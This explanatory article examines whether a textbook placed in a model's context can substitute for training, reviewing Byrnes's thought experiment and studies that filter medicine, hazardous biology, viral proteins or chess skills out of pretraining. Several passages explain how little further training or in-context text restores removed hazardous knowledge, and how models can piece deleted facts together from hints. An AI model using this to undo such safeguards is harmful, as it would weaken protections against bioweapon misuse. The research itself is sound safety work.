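# Can a textbook in context replace what a language model would have learned in training?

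## What does it mean to replace learned competence with a textbook?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets its knowledge from the enormous amount of text it was trained on and from the prompt, the text a user supplies along with a question. The effects of the two are usually hard to separate, because almost any document pasted into a prompt is about subjects that the training text also covered. Testing what the prompt can do alone requires a whole field that is absent from the training text and appears only in the prompt.

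In 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes framed this as a thought experiment. He imagined a new field of science, wildly different from anything in a model's training data, and a giant textbook on it placed in the prompt while the model's weights (the numbers inside it that training sets) stay fixed. He asked whether the model could understand the field, criticise it and build on it, and answered "absolutely not".

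He also described a version that someone could in principle run. They would train a model from scratch on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing that builds on it, then give it one or more linear algebra textbooks and ask tricky questions that the books don't directly answer. He predicted that the model would fail here too, and said that nobody had done the experiment. In his view, the concepts of linear algebra (matrices, rank, determinants, eigenvectors) depend on one another so much that almost any sentence in the textbook makes no sense to a reader who doesn't know the rest, and a model with fixed weights cannot learn them gradually over several weeks as a student does.

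### Weights, tokens and the context window

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences another's, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word piece) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the right answer more likely. Pretraining runs through trillions of tokens, far more than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Parametric knowledge is the knowledge that training has stored in the weights, which the model can use without being shown it.

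Once a company releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed, so new material has to come in through the context window, which is the text the model can read at once when it answers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Fortune (2023) that the window of its model Claude held 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, roughly the length of a short book. By early 2026 he was speaking of a million tokens. At the same rate, that is some 750,000 words, enough for more than one thick textbook, so the size of the window no longer prevents Byrnes's experiment.

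In-context learning means doing a task better because of material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Amodei recalls giving an early OpenAI GPT model a list of house prices and floor areas. The model would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the data, though it had never seen that list before. It learned something from the prompt, but it is less clear that it learned a new concept, since ordinary text is full of numbers and of quantities that rise together. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on models that would go on learning after release, suggests more generally that in-context learning probably recombines representations the model already has, and that forming new abstractions may require changing the weights. The linear algebra experiment would be a good way to test this.

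### Amodei's contrary view

Byrnes was arguing against a hope he attributed to Amodei, that longer context might provide much of continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack this ability. If a user explains something to a model in one conversation, the model no longer has that explanation in the next.

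In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that pretraining and reinforcement learning already give a model far broader knowledge than any person has. In-context learning, which also already exists, adds something like human learning on the job, though "a little weaker and a little short term". He noted that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He thought training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, meaning AI that amounts to a large population of top experts, but he wasn't sure and said there might be gaps.

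He treated continual learning proper, in which a single model learns on the job, as a separate problem, and saw a good chance that Anthropic or others would solve it within a year or two. One idea he mentioned was to make the context longer, which he considered an engineering problem. Transformer quotes an earlier remark of his that continual learning may turn out to be easier than it seems.

His best evidence was programming, where a new employee may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can start work once the code is in its context. Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the code itself records so much of what a programmer has to know about a project. Patel's counterexample was a video editor, who spends months learning an employer's tastes and an audience's preferences, very little of which anyone writes down.

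That objection is weaker against a textbook, whose purpose is to write things down. The programming example has a different problem. A model that opens an unfamiliar codebase has already seen the programming language, the common libraries and the usual ways of organising a program millions of times, so only the arrangement is new to it. Byrnes agrees that models are very good with concepts from their training data, so he can accept Amodei's example and keep his prediction.

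The same goes for the most striking mathematical result of the year. One of Byrnes's reasons for doubt was that mathematicians apparently agreed that language models had not been coming up with useful new conceptual frames. Then, in November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). After that, it would be odd to argue that models cannot make deep progress in mathematics. But Claude had been trained on the existing literature of number theory, so the proof is little evidence of what a model can do when it has to learn a field from a book.

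So Amodei and Byrnes disagree less directly than they seem to. Amodei's claim is about models that have nearly all their knowledge in their weights and a little new material in context. Byrnes asks about models that have little of the relevant knowledge in their weights and most of it in context. He cares about this case because he thinks a country of geniuses would have to develop whole new sciences, each building on the last, as he suggests human geniuses would if they were sealed away for a hundred years. If most valuable work needs few concepts that aren't already in the training data, Amodei could be right about the economy even if Byrnes is right about whether a textbook in context can replace training.

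### Facts, procedures, concepts and fluency

"Knowing linear algebra" covers several things, and a textbook might supply some of them and not others.

Facts are the easiest part of learned competence to replace with a textbook. A model that finds in the book that the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries can repeat it. Procedures are harder, because the model has to carry them out correctly on numbers that are not in the book. For example, to use row reduction, the standard method for solving a system of linear equations, a model can follow the worked example line by line without much idea of what the method is for.

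Whether someone has a concept becomes clear when a problem doesn't say which chapter applies. Suppose a question describes how a population moves between three cities each year and asks where it will settle, without using the word "eigenvector." Someone who has the concept recognizes that the question is about an eigenvector, while someone who has only the facts and the recipes may not know what to look up.

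Byrnes imagines an adult from 30,000 BC who is given the contents of a thousand textbooks and told to invent a cheaper LIDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. He finds an entry from a laser safety manual on how much energy a reflected pulse may carry. The entry is correct but useless to him, because he doesn't know what a laser or a nanosecond is. The story is persuasive that facts are of little use without concepts, but it is a little unfair to textbooks. A safety manual assumes a reader who knows the subject, while a decent introductory textbook defines its terms and builds on what the reader already knows. The question is whether that is enough for a model.

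Practice adds fluency, which includes speed, few mistakes, and a sense of which approaches will probably work and which will waste time. Textbooks contain exercises for this reason, and reading the exercises is not the same as doing them. Byrnes argues that no system of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert of 35. A model can work exercises inside its context window and refer back to its solutions, so some practice is possible there, but it lasts only as long as the text stays in the window.

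From here on, competence means being able to solve new problems in a domain (a body of knowledge and skill, such as medicine, a language or programming), not just to repeat or find its facts. Competence draws on all four.

### The ideal experiment

Byrnes's linear algebra test involves one model. A single score would be hard to interpret because it wouldn't show how much came from the book, or how well an ordinary model of the same size would have done. Researchers could measure both by training two models alike, except for removing the domain from one model's data. The filtered model and its unfiltered twin would each take the same exam twice, closed-book (without the textbook in the prompt) and open-book (with it). Researchers have measured some of these four scores for other domains. The scores below are invented, on an exam marked out of 100.

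| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 27 (general ability, guesswork, leakage) | 80 (the same, plus the textbook) |
| Unfiltered twin | 55 (what training on the domain gives) | 90 (training on the domain, plus the textbook) |

Leakage is domain knowledge that reaches a model even though its developers meant to filter it out. The top left cell, which tests the filtered model without the textbook, is partly a check for leakage. A high score there would suggest that the filtering had failed or that the exam didn't require linear algebra.

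Two measures summarise the table. Both are this reference's own, and other authors may cut the same data differently.

Recovered share = (filtered open-book − filtered closed-book) ÷ (twin closed-book − filtered closed-book)

Remaining gap = twin open-book − filtered open-book

The recovered share is the number of points the textbook adds to the filtered model's score, divided by the number of points lost to filtering. With the invented scores, the textbook adds 80 − 27 = 53 points and filtering removed 55 − 27 = 28, so the recovered share is 53/28, or 189%. The remaining gap is the difference between the two models' scores when both have the textbook, which here is 90 − 80 = 10 points.

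### Why 189% is not replacement

The 189% figure is high partly because it compares a model that can look things up with one that has to remember them. The filtered model with the book beats the twin without it by 25 points, and for some practical purposes that may be all a user cares about. But the twin also gains from the book, 35 points in this example, because training leaves a model with patchy recall of formulas and definitions, which the book supplies. Any reader who can find the right page can gain those points without being competent in the subject.

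Suppose 60 of the exam's 100 marks are for questions whose answers are in the textbook, and 40 are for new problems (the figures are again invented).

| | Look-up questions (60 marks) | New problems (40 marks) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model, closed-book | 20 | 7 | 27 |
| Filtered model, open-book | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Unfiltered twin, closed-book | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Unfiltered twin, open-book | 60 | 30 | 90 |

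On the look-up questions, the recovered share is 40/10, or 400%, and no gap remains. On the new problems, it is 13/18, or 72%, and the entire gap of 10 points remains, which is a quarter of the available marks. The headline figure of 189% combines the two, so an examiner could raise or lower it just by changing the number of look-up questions.

The recovered share is also unreliable when the closed-book gap is small, because it divides by that gap. If the filtered model scored 50 and its twin 52, a textbook that added ten points would yield a recovered share of 500%, which would mean almost nothing. A gap that small could also be due to chance. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained on identical data will still differ by a point or two on most exams, and a careful experimenter would train several of each.

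A remaining gap of zero also doesn't show by itself that the textbook replaced training. The exam may have been so easy that both models scored near the maximum, or it may have contained only questions whose answers could be looked up in the book. The gap is informative when the problems are new and hard enough that even the twin, with the book open, gets a fair number of them wrong.

Even then, an exam falls short of what Byrnes asked for. His model has to criticise the field and build on it, which is hard to measure with a marking scheme. The linear algebra version has an advantage over a wholly new science because the experimenters know what comes next. They could supply a textbook that stops before the later theorems and see whether the filtered model finds any of them. They could also compare its attempts with those of a second model that had learned the same early material in training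 but had never seen the later theorems either.

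## How completely can a domain be removed from training?

The ideal experiment needs a filtered model, which is hard to make. A training set of billions of words is too large to read by hand, so developers train a classifier, a smaller model that scores text for how likely it is to belong to the domain, and remove the text that scores high. How completely this removes the domain depends on how much domain text the classifier misses and how much about the domain can be inferred from the rest.

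Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from training while keeping biology. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, since a developer might want a model that is good at biology but useless for making a bioweapon. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights) on a collection of educational web pages.

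### Documents, masks and gaps

A gardening page might mention that a dirty cut can cause tetanus and describe how doctors treat it. Rathi and Radford compared three ways of handling such a page.

In document filtering, a classifier gives each page one score, and the developer deletes the page if the score is above a threshold. A page that is mostly about gardening but includes some information about tetanus stays, so the model learns about tetanus from it.

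In loss masking, the classifier scores each token separately. The model still receives the words about tetanus as input, but the loss excludes its predictions of them, so training doesn't adjust the weights to make those words more likely. The sentence stays coherent, which helps the model learn from the surrounding text about gardening. The drawback is that the model may learn something about what the medical words mean by using them as context.

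Token removal skips the same steps and also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. This keeps the medical words out of the model's input but leaves gaps in the text.

Scattered mentions like the one on tetanus are common. By the classifier's count, only 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, and in about 40% medical tokens made up a tenth of the text or less. Deleting whole documents also removed a lot of non-medical text. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in them were medical. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2 as an earlier example of a model learning from scattered text. OpenAI trained it on English pages, a few of which quoted a line or two of French, and it learned some basic French.

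To label single tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often name. They found 600 medical features in one of Google's models, marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, and extended the marks to neighbouring words, so that all of "insert the catheter" counts as medical, not just "catheter". They then trained a small classifier to imitate these labels, and it got about 11% of tokens wrong.

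How much is removed also depends on how the domain is defined. Rathi and Radford counted diagnosis, treatment, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health, epidemiology or pregnancy, so even a perfect classifier would have left in a good deal of text about sick people.

### Chance scores and a 7,000-fold slowdown

On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing. They did not get noticeably worse at subjects far from medicine, but those trained with token filtering got slightly worse at biology.

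The models' written answers are more revealing. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model described food contaminated with a bacterium. The model trained with document filtering also described food, but named the wrong germs. The model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying and social media. Another AI model graded the answers and marked those from the token-filtered models correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

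Chance scores are weak evidence of complete removal because these models are small. A model may have learned a fair amount of medicine and still fail a licensing exam. In early tests, Rathi and Radford found that models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak to pass even without filtering, so a low score couldn't show whether the filter had worked.

A finer measure is the loss, a model's average error in predicting held-out text. Rathi and Radford measured each filtered model's loss on medical articles and calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. For the largest models, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 times, meaning that an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times.

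A moderate difference in loss can produce a 7,000-fold difference in compute, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that the model knew 7,000 times less medicine. Masking and removal also directly affect the prediction of medical words, which is what the loss measures, so Rathi and Radford also used exams and written answers.

In experiments that filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens, stricter filtering of medicine always made the models worse at biology too, although token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same damage to medicine. Strict filtering can also discard a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the classifier behind Deep Ignorance, a set of models trained without hazardous biology, caught 98% of the relevant documents,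 but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

### What the classifier misses

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to remove. With ordinary data filtering, a model's Spanish improved quickly once even a few Spanish stories got past the filter.

Their alternative, selective gradient masking, keeps all the training data. They reserved a small part of the network for Spanish. Stories labelled as Spanish could change only the reserved weights, and some of the English stories ran with those weights switched off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. Spanish stories that nobody had labelled could change any weight. Surprisingly, and usefully, they mostly changed the reserved ones, presumably because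 the network was already processing Spanish there.

In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens along with all the English. Leakage, the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, was therefore 0.7%. With ordinary filtering it would be 100% by definition, since every Spanish story the filter misses trains the model in full. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but all these models are tiny. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English.

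Removing a domain from Wikipedia is harder because its subjects overlap. Shilov and colleagues compared a weak filter, which removed only articles classified as biology, with a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The model trained with the strict filter was worse at biology, so the model trained with the weak filter had learned some biology from articles on those other subjects. The strict filter also made the model worse at the other subjects themselves. Selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter and preserved more knowledge of the other subjects than the strict filter, but used about 5% more compute.

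A model can learn about the domain from text that clearly falls outside it, as well as from domain text that the classifier misses. Even a perfect classifier would not remove the outside text.

### How much the rest of the text supplies

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this in chess, where it is possible to be exact. Their main models take a game as a list of moves and predict the next one. A player whose king is under attack is in check and must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. Check occurs on about 7% of boards, and a program can determine whether any move is legal.

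Their method, target thinning, is loss masking applied to a single skill. They left all the moves in the text but kept only a fraction f of the training steps in which the model predicts a reply to check, so f ranges from 0 (no supervision) to 1 (full supervision). They measured competence, q, as the probability the model puts on legal replies, divided by the total probability it puts on legal replies and moves that leave the king in check.

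A model could be bad at check because it lacks the training steps involving check or because it is bad at chess in general. To separate the two, Marosi and Antal compared models at the same background loss, which is the prediction error on all other positions. With only 10% of the check steps, a small model reached a competence of 0.70 later than a fully supervised one, after its background loss had fallen by another 0.40 nats (the unit of loss). Removing the same proportion of steps at random caused no delay.

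They then derived how competence depends on f. The formula uses odds, q/(1 − q), so a competence of 0.8 means odds of 4. For any position,

odds(L, f) = f × odds(L, 1) + (1 − f) × odds(L, 0)

Suppose the model's prediction is a weighted average over everything in its training that resembles the current position. Real replies to check have weight f, and other chess moves have a fixed weight. Real replies are always legal, so all the weight on illegal moves comes from the other chess moves and does not change with f. The weight on legal moves increases linearly with f, so the odds of a legal move do too.

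The formula also gives a measure of what the rest of the games contribute, which Marosi and Antal call corpus support and write as τ:

τ / (1 + τ) = odds(L, 0) / odds(L, 1)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that full supervision gives odds of 20 and no supervision gives odds of 1. Then τ is about 0.05, so the rest of the chess is worth about 5% of the real replies. A model with f = 0.1 should have odds of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9.

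The formula describes some skills well but is not a general law. For check, it predicted the odds of 15 partly supervised small models with a typical error of about 4%, using only a fully supervised model and one with no supervision. It also did well for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on web text. For six other skills it was much less accurate, and for one of them, matching brackets, it was off by a factor of about five, unless Marosi and Antal fitted an extra parameter.

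Corpus support fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.014 late in training, which helps to explain why filtering had a larger effect on larger models in several of these experiments. Rathi and Radford found this pattern, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports it for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. In chess, the model with no supervision kept improving at check as it got better at chess, and the gap grew because the fully supervised model improved faster. A larger effect therefore does not necessarily mean that larger filtered models know less about the removed domain.

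The same thing happened in models that read protein sequences. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data. Increasing model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the filtered models' predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins, but only 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered models' predictions. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

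How well the remaining data makes up for a removed domain varies a lot between domains. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mostly on those families, so data on other viruses apparently did little to replace what was removed. They trained only one model of each kind, so small differences could be due to chance.

### A chess model that ignores check

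The most informative result in Marosi and Antal's work is that the model with no supervision had not learned that a player in check has to respond. When in check, it put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been under attack, compared with 2% for the fully supervised model.

But when its choice was limited to legal replies, the model did nearly as well as its fully supervised twin, even though it had not learned that it had to get out of check. The legal reply it ranked highest matched the human player's move in 64% of positions, against 68% for the twin and 30% by chance.

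Target thinning leaves the replies to check in the text, so the model had still read thousands of them, although it never had to predict one. Marosi and Antal therefore trained more models on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models picked the human's move from the legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for fully supervised models.

A harder test used pairs of boards with the same two candidate moves, one legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. A model that ignored the board would never get both right. The smallest model trained without checks preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs, and the largest in 78%. Fully supervised models did so in 93–97% of pairs, so the models trained without checks had only part of the skill.

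These models presumably learned as much as they did because players protect their kings even when they aren't in check. They don't move the king onto attacked squares or move a piece that is shielding it. When Marosi and Antal stopped training a model on positions where a normal-looking move would expose the king, corpus support fell by 63%. Removing random positions instead reduced it by a third or less.

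The models' missing knowledge does not seem to have been one general rule, either. Marosi and Antal gave one model 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block. That model became much better at answering knight checks but slightly worse in positions where the only legal reply is a block. A person told that the king must get out of check would have improved at both.

### How little training brings a skill back

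If a model already has most of a skill, it should need only a little training to learn the rest. Marosi and Antal tested this by restoring the missing training steps. Starting from the most advanced point of each run, chess models that had received no supervision reached the target level at check after at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a model of the same size needs from scratch.

That figure leaves out a 50-step warm-up. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, keeps running averages of its recent adjustments, and Marosi and Antal used the warm-up to restore these before putting replies to check back into the training data. Including the warm-up raises the figure to 3.1–7.5%. This higher range is the better measure of how much additional training was needed, but it overstates how much new material the model needed, since the warm-up contained none.

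Training on the rest of the games prepared models for check in particular, rather than just making them faster at learning anything. One experiment compared the real rule with a permuted one, which swaps the correct replies for other moves according to a fixed scheme. The two rules are equally regular, and models starting from scratch needed almost the same number of tokens to learn either. Models that already played chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the permuted rule as for the real one.

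The largest test used the programming language Rust. Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the Rust from a 7-billion-parameter model's training text. The model then predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for the same model trained on unfiltered text. After they put the Rust back, the filtered model closed half of that gap within 9.4 million tokens of ordinary mixed text, or 2.1% of what the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. At Rust's usual share of that text, about 21,000 of those tokens were Rust, much less than a textbook contains.

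The 2.1% figure makes learning Rust look a little too easy, because it excludes the 259,000 tokens of Rust left in the filtered model's training data. Counting those, the model had read 28% as much Rust as the twin had at the same accuracy. Writing programs is a better test of competence than predicting terms. On 212 short programming tasks, 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled (were valid enough to run), compared with 45% of the twin's. After both models trained on another 500 million tokens of mixed text, the figures were 37% and 41%.

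Medical knowledge may return even faster. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the document filtering with their own models and then trained them on medical research articles. The table compares their result with three others.

| Study | Model and missing domain | Point reached | Further training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters, medicine | Unfiltered twin's loss on medical articles | About 100,000 tokens of medical articles |
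| Marosi and Antal | 7 billion, Rust (3% left in) | Half of the gap in predicting Rust terms | 9.4 million tokens of mixed text |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million, biology | Unfiltered twin's loss on biology articles | 85–92 million tokens of biology |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, viral proteins | Unfiltered twin's loss on viral proteins | Under $80 of computing |

A short book's worth of articles probably isn't enough to learn medicine. Some of the filtered model's gain must have come from learning the style of medical papers, because it was now being trained on research articles and tested on others, whereas its unfiltered twin had learned medicine from educational web pages.

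The studies also disagree about how model size affects the further training needed, as a share of the original training. Rathi and Radford found that this share falls as models get larger, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rises. One difference is that Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, and Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

Filtering still keeps something out of the weights that later deletion leaves behind. Chess models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had learned it and then had it trained out of them.

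Glarou and Jaggi went further by adding training steps that push the model away from predicting medical text. Their largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens of articles instead of 100,000. The extra training may be useful for safety, but it would spoil a textbook experiment, because a model trained to get medicine wrong differs from one never trained on it.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

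A model can also work out a missing fact from hints in its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 further (fine-tuned it) only on distances between known cities and an unknown one, labelled City 50337. No document named the unknown city. Afterwards, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people eat there, without any of the distances in the prompt. In other tests, it worked out simple functions from pairs of numbers.

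Treutlein, Choi and colleagues worried that even if a developer deleted every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data, a model might still piece it together from the remaining hints. They found that models did this unreliably, especially smaller models and when the patterns were complicated, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

The result is less worrying than it looks when a whole domain is removed, because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris, France and the distances between cities, and only had to learn that a new label referred to something familiar. A model trained without medicine has no existing concept of botulism to connect the hints to. It might deduce that badly canned food causes some illness, but it would have to deduce far more to work out the rest of medicine.

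### What "removed" can mean

A developer who says that medicine has been removed from a model might mean that the classifier found no more medical text, that the model fails medical exams, or that it would need as much medical text to learn the subject as an untrained model would. Filtering can achieve the first two, at least for small models. None of these experiments comes close to the third, which would be the wrong goal for a textbook experiment anyway, because an untrained model can't read. Byrnes's student of linear algebra has likewise already had years of arithmetic and school algebra.

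The filtered model has to be trained on what a reader of the book would already know, and on nothing the book is supposed to teach. In linear algebra, the two are hard to separate. Byrnes would remove the subject and everything that builds on it, including much of physics, statistics and computer graphics. School exercises with two equations and two unknowns would presumably stay, and they already contain much of the idea behind row reduction.

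Much leakage doesn't show up in the closed-book score, and this is the larger problem because an experimenter can't see it and allow for it. One of Marosi and Antal's models read molecules written as strings of characters, and had never had to predict the digit that closes a ring of atoms. It gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004, which would count as complete ignorance on any exam. After two training steps, the probability was 0.36. Among models that scored near the bottom, the scores correctly predicted which would acquire the skill sooner in 53% of pairs, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

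A textbook could have the same effect as those two steps. If a filtered model scores at chance, reads the book and then does well, the book may have taught it the subject, or it may have supplied one missing piece to a model that already had most of the subject. The recovered share would be the same in both cases. An experimenter might be able to tell them apart by borrowing the permuted rule. This would mean writing a second textbook, as clear and consistent as the first, for a version of the subject with its rules changed, and setting an exam on that version too. If the model learned much more from the real book than from the altered one, a good part of its success with the real book would have come from its training.

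## What happens when a model trained without a domain is given the missing material?

Two research groups have given text from a missing domain to a model trained without it, then compared that model with a twin trained on the domain. One group removed hazardous biology from the training data, and its model nearly caught up with the twin when given abstracts of biology papers. The other group trained its model only on text from before 1931, and that model stayed far behind its twin when shown Python programs.

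Neither group supplied a textbook, so each ran only part of the ideal experiment. Both kept the model's weights fixed while it processed the text, whereas Marosi and Antal restored missing chess skills through further training.

### Removing hazardous biology

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify the model, and the company can no longer monitor how people use it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether such a model would be safer if its training text left out the biology most relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more academic papers, encyclopedia articles and written instructions. One model was trained on all of this text, and the others on filtered versions, with some text repeated to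 keep the total at 550 billion tokens.

To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model read 15,231 papers on the hazardous topics and list technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. A program then flagged every document that contained at least two of the 6,178 resulting terms. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the web pages and 9% of the later mixture. The weak filter treated the web pages the same way, but in the later mixture a classifier rechecked the flagged documents and restored nearly half. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

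The closed-book results come from a public exam of harmless questions on related biology, each with four possible answers. Many of the questions can be answered correctly without reading them. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly. On the other 868, the unfiltered model scored 43%, the weakly filtered model 34% and the strongly filtered model 35%.

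The filtered models scored above the 25% expected from random guessing, but that may not have been because they knew biology. O'Brien and colleagues also gave a version of the exam that didn't show the four answers together, and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer separately. The unfiltered model scored 36% on this version, and the filtered models scored 24% and 27%, which is about chance. Most of the filtered models' advantage over guessing on the first version therefore probably came from skill at multiple-choice tests.

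Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' reading. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, using passages chosen so that a reader needs the whole text to guess it. The unfiltered and strongly filtered models both scored 47%, and the weakly filtered model scored 54%. This matters because a model that reads badly would gain little from any book in an open-book exam.

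### With the abstract in the prompt

For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of papers on the hazardous topics. They asked for questions that an expert could answer without the abstract and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it. Each model took the test twice, once with the relevant abstract in the prompt and once without.

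Without the abstract, the filtered model scored close to chance. With it, the model scored slightly below the unfiltered model's open-book score, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, which worked on the project with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. O'Brien and colleagues present the scores as a bar chart, so the two measures can only be estimated roughly. The remaining gap is small but above zero. The recovered share is probably well over 100%, because the filtered model nearly matched the unfiltered model's open-book score, and the unfiltered model presumably also did much better with the abstract than without it.

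That high share would mean little, because the closed-book gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was probably small. On the public exam, it was only about 9 points, partly because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the full exam right. The unfiltered model had learned so little of the subject that almost any useful text would more than make up for the filtering.

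The way Claude wrote the questions matters even more. Suppose an abstract says that aphids spread a certain tulip virus, and the question asks what spreads it. A reader can find the virus's name in the abstract and copy "aphids" without knowing what a virus is. The questions were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so they test only whether the reader can look up an answer. None of them is like the new problems in the invented linear algebra exam.

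Within those limits, the test seems sound. The filtered models scored 49% and 57% on the public exam's easily guessed questions, so they could guess answers when the questions allowed it. Their near-chance scores on Claude's questions without the abstracts suggest that few of those questions were easy to guess, and that the later gain came from the abstracts.

Another possibility is that any biology text would have helped by getting the model used to the vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar in another experiment, where they trained models on biology papers that Claude had rewritten to be false. They expected this to suppress the dangerous knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often went up. They suspect the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit the exam's weaknesses. A simple control for the open-book test would be to give the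 model the wrong abstract from the same field and see whether its score still improved.

### The textbook and the answer booklet

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) included a similar control in *NanoKnow*, a related experiment on general knowledge. They used nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public, and searched that text for the answers to thousands of quiz and reading questions to tell which answers a model had probably seen in training. When they gave a 1.9-billion-parameter model a passage on a related subject that did not contain the answer, its accuracy on one set of questions fell from 23% to 19%. Since a passage without the answer distracted at least these models, it is less likely that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models improved just because their prompts contained biology text.

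Gu and colleagues also compared two kinds of helpful passage, using questions from SQuAD, which people wrote about particular Wikipedia passages. On questions whose answers were in their training text, the three largest nanochat models averaged 22% with no passage, 58% with about 200 words from a web page that happened to contain the answer, and 77% with the passage the question was written about. Gu and colleagues liken the web page to a textbook and the original passage to an answer booklet.

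The abstracts in *Deep Ignorance* are more like answer booklets than textbooks. Claude wrote each question from an abstract, so their wording probably matches closely, and the model didn't have to search for the relevant passage. A textbook would word the same information differently and surround it with hundreds of pages on other topics. The 19-point difference between the two kinds of passage gives a rough idea of how much an answer booklet can inflate a model's score, even on questions that only require looking something up.

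*NanoKnow* may also help explain why *Deep Ignorance*'s filtered models did not quite catch up. EleutherAI suggests that a model does best when it can combine what is in its weights with what is in its prompt, and *NanoKnow* found signs of this. With the original passage in the prompt, the larger models were 4 to 6 points more accurate, as judged by another language model, on questions whose answers had been in their training text than on questions whose answers had not.

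This is weaker evidence than a comparison of twins, because the two groups of questions differ in other ways. Gu and colleagues counted an answer as seen only if its exact words appeared in the training text. Long or oddly phrased answers are less likely to appear word for word, and a model is also less likely to reproduce them exactly. When Gu and colleagues required the model's answer to match exactly, the difference grew to between 10 and 13 points. Some of the smaller difference they found without that requirement may also be due to the questions. Still, it is in the direction we would expect if familiarity with a subject helped a model read about it.

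### Reading compared with further training

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of papers about the hazardous topics. The models' exam scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. This seems odd, because a single abstract in the prompt had brought a filtered model close to the unfiltered one.

The exams were different, though. The public exam covers the whole field, so a model that trained on a paper must still recall the right detail from among thousands of papers, after training on much other text. In the open-book test, the right detail is in the prompt. A few hundred words in the prompt help more than training on thousands of papers when someone has already selected the relevant passage.

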